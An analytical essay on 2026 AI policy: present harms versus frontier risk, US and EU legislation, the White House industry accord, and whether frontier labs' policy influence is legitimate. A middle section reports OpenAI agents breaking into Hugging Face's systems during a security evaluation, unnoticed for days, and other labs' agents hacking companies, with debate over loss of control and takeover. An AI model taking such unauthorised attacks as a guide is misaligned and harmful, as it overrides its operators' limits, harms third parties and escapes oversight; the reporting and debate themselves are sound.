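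That changed somewhat in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed. Present harms still drew attention that autumn, though critics had feared they would be crowded out. In October, the AI Now Institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres. The institute's *Press* page lists coverage of the event by outlets including C-SPAN and *Gizmodo*, followed by a discussion of how Americans had voted against data centres in the midterms. Public anger about data centres was already well established by then. *The Nation* reports that in a Wisconsin poll in March 2026, 69% agreed that the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits.

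### Why policymakers are different

A minister who convenes one summit, or a committee with time for six hearings, has to leave some issues out, while a citizen filling in a survey can express concern about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

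The Bletchley summit is the obvious example of frontier risk crowding out present harms, since its organisers left discrimination and mass automation mostly to other forums. Specialists may be more prone than the public to neglect present harms because they talk mainly to each other. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told an audience of AI researchers that they were having the wrong nightmares. When someone objected that everybody already knew about problems like chatbot addiction, she answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

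A House of Lords committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's list of near-term dangers included cyberattacks, which many people would consider a frontier risk.

### Money and official remits

The critics' funders continued to support them as frontier risk drew more attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on AI's present effects.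 Attention to frontier risk may even have helped by making AI in general seem more urgent to donors. But foundations often decide on grants many months ahead, so awards from 2023 are weak evidence about funding since then.

The critics have a better case on government spending. In February 2024 Britain announced £10 million to help the existing regulators that deal with present harms prepare for AI. It had started its frontier taskforce with £100 million. The comparison is rough, because regulators have their own budgets and the taskforce had to buy computing power. It also does not show that the regulators would otherwise have received the £100 million. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance that it was not minimising present harms.

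The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned".

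Kyle defended the institute's new name in a statement to the UK Parliament, saying it reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on". In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he told a committee chair that others were dealing with bias. But "always" overstates the continuity, because the institute's founding paper of November 2023 included biased outputs and discrimination among the effects the institute planned to evaluate.

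A public body did drop a present harm from its remit, but in the same announcement Kyle created a team to work on other present harms from criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. He kept the harms that concern police and security agencies and dropped those that concern civil rights lawyers. He also took the word "safety" out of the body's name and announced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services and encourage growth. National security and economic growth explain the narrower remit at least as well as fear of extinction does.

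US policy has tended to take up and drop the two sets of concerns together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

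### What legislatures passed

Laws are the easiest place to look for crowding out, because anyone can count them. These are some of the main American ones since 2024:

| Law | Signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Discrimination by automated systems in hiring, lending and similar decisions |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones |
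| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| SB 243 (California) | October 2025 | Companion chatbots, especially for minors and people at risk of suicide |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Severe harm from frontier models |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrow. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. An algorithm that wrongly cut off ten thousand people's benefits one at a time would not meet this definition. The RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents quickly.

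These laws do not seem to have exhausted legislators' willingness to regulate AI, at least in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a chatbot law, two weeks after SB 53. SB 243 is tougher in one respect, because people injured by an operator's violation can sue, while only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53.

Newsom did veto a present-harms bill that autumn, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, which would have restricted automated firing and discipline. He objected that it burdened businesses using even innocuous software, a common complaint about regulation that has nothing to do with frontier risk. A year earlier, he had used present harms as one reason to veto SB 1047, a stricter frontier-safety bill, objecting that it ignored whether a model was making critical decisions about people.

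Colorado's law has faced more opposition. Under pressure from business, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Trump singled it out in a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws in general. The order also threatens laws like SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act is the critics' most favourable example. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare were to follow a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months. The proposal would postpone the rules closest to present harms after those closest to frontier risk had begun on time, as the crowding-out theory predicts, though the Commission's reasons were unfinished technical standards and the competitiveness of European firms. Industry influence may well explain the delay, but Kak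 and Myers West had described that kind of influence months before the Bletchley summit, and it did not depend on talk of extinction.

People harmed by AI can also sue without waiting for policymakers to address their concerns. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that a job applicant could pursue age-discrimination claims over hiring software, under a 1967 statute, on behalf of others in his position. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers who confided in chatbots.

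The visible obstacles to laws on present harms are business opposition and a federal government hostile to regulation, and supporters of frontier-safety laws face both too. Still, more laws on present harms might have passed if frontier risk had received no attention.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), people had for years dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. In 2023, Whittaker had described the wider danger as "made up".

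Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks headlines about machines going rogue got the event wrong. "This is actually a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility," she says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. In an interview with PBS (2026), she said that OpenAI had deliberately built agents that could attack computer systems, put them in a weakly secured environment and failed to monitor them, and that the company had admitted basic precautions would have caught the problem. She also said the agents cooperated because developers train them to. In her view, attributing intent to the agents helps OpenAI by excusing the company and advertising its models as immensely powerful.

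Her colleague Boyan Milanov made a similar point in the *New York Times* in October, holding AI companies responsible for failing to follow standard security protocols. Gebru had called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She was objecting that the company had made the incident sound less serious than it was, not dismissing it as a stunt. Some people online did dismiss it as a stunt, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this ridiculous because OpenAI took several days to notice the incident and law enforcement got involved.

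Khlaaf and Milanov are applying the principle from the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' reply that builders are responsible for what they build. This is convincing as a claim about blame. As Khlaaf says, a security researcher whose badly contained experiment attacked another company would be in serious trouble, whatever the program had "wanted". But the principle is a much weaker reason to deny that OpenAI lost control of its agents. Operators who cause a meltdown by skipping safety checks have still lost control of the reactor. People who worry about loss of control have long expected it to happen partly because companies in a race tend to be hasty and careless.

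The left-wing magazine that had carried the data-centre poll also published the opposing view. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that the summer's reports should leave readers afraid and in favour of aggressive regulation. He stresses the number of incidents, noting that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic admitted that its agents had hacked four other companies and Meta admitted to one. He also quotes people in the field, including Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in and felt it was more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover". Futrelle is not alone on the left. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol in April to discuss uncontrolled AI.

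The further incidents make it harder to blame a brief lapse at one company. They fit Khlaaf's account if the whole industry is careless, and Futrelle's if capable agents are hard to contain. Both conditions are probably true. Cotra's "halfway" is harder to use because nobody knows how much remains, if anything does.

In practice, Khlaaf and Futrelle want much the same thing from government. Khlaaf is asking for mandatory audits, as in aviation and nuclear power, in which the company does not choose the auditors and they can see everything they need. That would go well beyond SB 53.

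### Loss of control and extinction

The break-in disproves the part of the 2023 premise that treated loss of control as fiction. Agents took actions that nobody had authorised against a company that had not agreed to take part, and their operator did not notice in time. By any ordinary definition, this is a present harm. Arguments on either side that contrast frontier risk with "real" harms therefore need revising.

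It also partly weakens the argument about unplugging the servers. Whittaker was right that people could unplug them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents never copied themselves out, and that their weights, the numbers that make up a model, kept running on OpenAI's own machines. But someone has to know there is a reason to unplug the servers, and nobody at OpenAI knew of one for several days.

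To cause human extinction, AI agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to stop them, have some means of killing people on an enormous scale, and follow a course of action that led them to use it. The July break-in is not evidence of any of these, nor does it show whether better monitoring would be enough to contain more capable agents.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This makes it hard to argue that companies invented the worry. But the survey does not show that the estimates are reliable, because the respondents had no past cases to learn from and the question combined extinction with outcomes that people would survive.

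Khlaaf calls the extinction claims unsubstantiated, and in *WIRED* in November 2026 she pointed to established methods of risk assessment as a better way to judge AI's dangers. Those methods do not require that a disaster has already happened. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimated the odds of a meltdown by working out the chain of failures that would lead to one and how likely each failure was. People who cite July's break-in as evidence that AI could cause human extinction could be asked for the same kind of analysis, as could people who are sure that no chain of failures leads from one to the other.

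## Whether frontier labs' influence over policy is legitimate

Companies that build frontier models get meetings that most campaigners never will. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, leaders of six technology companies signed safety standards with President Trump. Critics and labs largely agree that building the models gives companies this access, but they disagree about whether it should.

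Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats influence as a reason to build frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he helped found the company to reduce the risk from everyone's models, partly by example and partly by "advocating carefully for appropriate societal guardrails". He adds that the example works better when it comes from the leading company. He is writing mostly about influence over rivals, but being in the lead surely helps with governments too. The accountability scholars object to this because they don't think a company's position in a commercial race should determine its say over the rules.

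The critics rarely define legitimacy, but their writing contains four tests for it: whether the people shaping policy are free of conflicts of interest, whether the people AI affects have a real say, whether anyone can enforce the companies' duties, and whether evaluators are independent.

### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The standards that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September run to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The main promises, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), are that each company will put "robust internal controls" in place, have an external auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking other systems "in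 unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft did not, although it is developing its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies were already doing some of what they promised.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, argues that AI development should slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and safety work needs time to catch up. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei asked governments to require other labs to do the same.

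In November he outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limits, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Conflicts of interest

At Bletchley, Kak objected to people with a direct stake in the outcome driving the discussion. The same objection applies to the White House accord, because the people who signed for the companies run the businesses that the standards cover. Trump also said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other."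 Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework".

Rivals might in principle judge each other harshly, since each gains when another's failings are exposed. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after the meeting that developers were "moving together as one".

Amodei's plan is harder to judge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Karpf also argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, because governments would require rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

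This is convincing about testing, but less so about speed limits. A compulsory wait affects the leading lab first and might let others catch up, but if everyone had to wait equally, it would preserve Anthropic's lead. So whether the plan favours Anthropic depends a good deal on how legislators write it.

The labs can also reply that they are not ordinary companies. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) tests this reply by comparing three companies' corporate structures with what they do. Google belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a separate trust that can choose directors.

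All three companies have said they mean to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that all three resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI. Training and running models takes ever more capital, which companies have to raise from investors, and it is unclear whether any of them can put the mission first when doing so would hurt their finances. Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

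If structure made much difference, Anthropic should behave noticeably differently from Google. But three companies that compete for the same customers and capital are a small sample, and comparing them can't show what a company with the same mission would do under less pressure. The claim about "any" tension is also too broad. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and OpenAI halted a model's rollout over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting.

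Lévesque's argument is stronger on the question of whether outsiders can rely on these structures. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. This excludes the wider public, even though humanity is the intended beneficiary.

### Who has a say

The campaigners who wrote to Rishi Sunak in 2023 wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have an equal seat. More than 30 people sat around Trump's table, including most of the country's technology billionaires. Trump also announced that the executives would calm local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs, a plan he had settled with the companies without the towns' agreement.

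A serious reply to this complaint is that an elected president who chooses self-regulation has more democratic authority than a campaign group that opposes it. Americans elected Trump, who has never hidden his dislike of AI regulation and who promised on the day of the signing that the government would not support "guardrails". The critics' disagreement is therefore partly with the government and would remain even if the companies had not been involved, though winning an election doesn't oblige a president to hear only one side.

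Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and suggests a slower pace to give people time to deliberate. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules should cover, with input from academia, civil society and industry. This is better than the White House guest list but much less than an equal seat, because the agency can collect everyone's input and still follow the advice of the group with the most lawyers.

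Kak disputes the premise that executives are the people to ask. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that in August, a month before the accord, she said the era of looking to "tech CEOs or tech luminaries" for answers to social and political questions was over. Her argument applies even if the executives are honest and well informed. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to fail, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear or who should get the profits.

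### Duties that someone can enforce

As at Bletchley, the critics want promises written into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break public promises.

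The accord may still have some force. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code when demands for regulation are growing. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". But eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for stricter measures, including mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. Neither the United States nor Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, joined them.

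Two days after the signing, Gebru also alleged regulatory capture. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they are lobbying for self-regulation so that courts will not hold them "liable through existing laws". She also considers the claims of existential risk overblown.

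Her description fits the accord quite well but fits Amodei's proposed legislation badly, because a government would enforce his rules. The accord also doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's computer fraud law, and the lawyers who brought it argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Existing law evidently worries the companies, as Gebru would hope, but it is so uncertain that injured people could spend years finding out whether they have a case.

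Kak puts less faith in the courts. After Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims that it had designed addictive products that harmed children, she called the settlement the least the company could do and said that society could not rely on fines or litigation "after harms have already transpired". She wants rules for the business model set in advance. The two positions are compatible, because people can sue now while legislators write rules. But liability alone would be a poor substitute for preventing a harm too large for any company to pay for.

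As written, Amodei's November outline does best on this test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government that can "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. But until a legislature acts, Anthropic's own commitments are voluntary, like those made at the White House.

### Evaluators who do not depend on the labs

The accord includes an "independent external auditor", but each company would find its own, which would not meet Heidy Khlaaf's standard for audits. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see far more. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished product.

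Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside labs can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn that much from the same funders depend on the industry, and that those who earn a fifth of it will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

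He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. But METR showed some independence in August, when it published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that was embarrassing for OpenAI.

Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf's objection, because it would put embedded evaluators into law, but it doesn't settle who would control them. Anthropic wants governments and industry to jointly set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded, which means the labs would help choose their own examiners. A government agency that paid evaluators from a compulsory levy on the labs would come closer to what Khlaaf wants.

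### What the labs can reply

The labs' best claim to a role in policy is their knowledge. They can examine a model months before anyone else, and they hold the records of what their agents did. A government that refused to listen to them would be writing rules for systems it had never seen. This is a strong argument for hearing evidence from the labs, and for compelling them to give it when they would prefer not to, but a weaker one for letting them help decide policy. In practice the two roles are hard to separate, because a lab that chooses what to disclose also influences what the government decides.

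The labs have also asked for rules that would bind them. OpenAI says it is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing and incident reporting, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. Critics can doubt, as they could before Bletchley, that the companies expect to get such rules. Still, labs evidently don't get everything they ask for. Amodei called for binding rules in mid-September and by the end of the month had a voluntary accord, which he described as "a start".

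Self-interest also doesn't make a warning false. Amodei predicts that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His shares in Anthropic are a reason to check this prediction carefully and to ask people without shares, but they don't determine whether it is right. The danger could be real even if Gebru's account of the marketing is entirely accurate.

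The critics' own legitimacy can also be questioned. Nobody elected the AI Now Institute. Foundations such as Ford pay for much of the work in this field, and they decide for themselves which harms deserve money. A researcher doesn't represent people on welfare just because she studies welfare algorithms. The critics do have less of a conflict of interest than the labs, since they don't sell the products they want regulated. Trade unions have a better claim to represent people than either the labs or the research institutes, because union members can vote their leaders out.

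### Three charges of capture

Three groups with little else in common accuse frontier labs of regulatory capture. Many accountability scholars, including Gebru, make this accusation. Connor Leahy, who made it around the time of the Bletchley summit, thinks the danger of extinction is real and that governments are letting the companies most likely to cause it continue. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to bring about state regulation that hurts start-ups. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that he also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

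| Who makes the charge | What the labs supposedly gain | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Self-regulation in place of liability | Hold companies liable under existing law |
| Leahy | Permission to keep building more dangerous systems | Cap computing power and ban superintelligence |
| Sacks | Strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford | Keep regulation light |

Sacks celebrated the accord as "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference that designed the post-war financial system. Gebru sees this kind of self-policing as capture. Leahy's position implies that both the accord and Amodei's plan are inadequate, because the labs would keep building under either.

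A policymaker who hears only that "experts warn of regulatory capture" learns almost nothing about what to do. The charge becomes useful once someone specifies the rule, who gains from it and what the public loses. Sacks's version fits Stigler's account of capture, but as an investor he has his own interests in the outcome.

### Assemblies and other alternatives

The critics mostly want ordinary government to do more. Their older proposals, such as outright bans and placing the burden of proof on companies, would need new laws, but others would not. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable. When executives called for regulation in September, advocates urged lawmakers to listen to independent experts rather than the executives, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say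 Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026).

The People's AI Assembly in October was meant to build public pressure behind such demands. Mayor Mamdani's support suggests that the assembly can reach people with power. He wants to restrict data centres, which are one part of the industry that local and state governments can stop. But the AI Now Institute, which co-hosted the event, already had a firm position on AI, so the assembly is better evidence of organised opposition than of what the public as a whole would choose.

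In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, make a separate proposal for a global citizens' assembly. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lot, so that they resemble the population, and give them time to hear evidence and deliberate. This one would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier labs and national governments.

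Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, bases the proposal on game theory. She thinks the AI race is closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing ahead whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only for fear that somebody else will. To slow down, labs and governments in this position need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe, rather than a world power to force them. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but Landemore hopes an independent assembly could.

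The assembly would pass the tests of representation and conflicts of interest more easily than anything the labs or the White House have offered. But it would help only if the parties really do prefer mutual cooperation to racing. On the day of the accord, Trump described the AI race as having a winner, a loser and no second place, and explained his reluctance to cooperate much with China by saying, "Why would I want to do anything?" A president who sees the race this way isn't holding back because he lacks reassurance that others will cooperate. He had, however, agreed with China the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The assembly's members would also need someone to explain frontier models to them, and many of the people best able to do so work for the labs.
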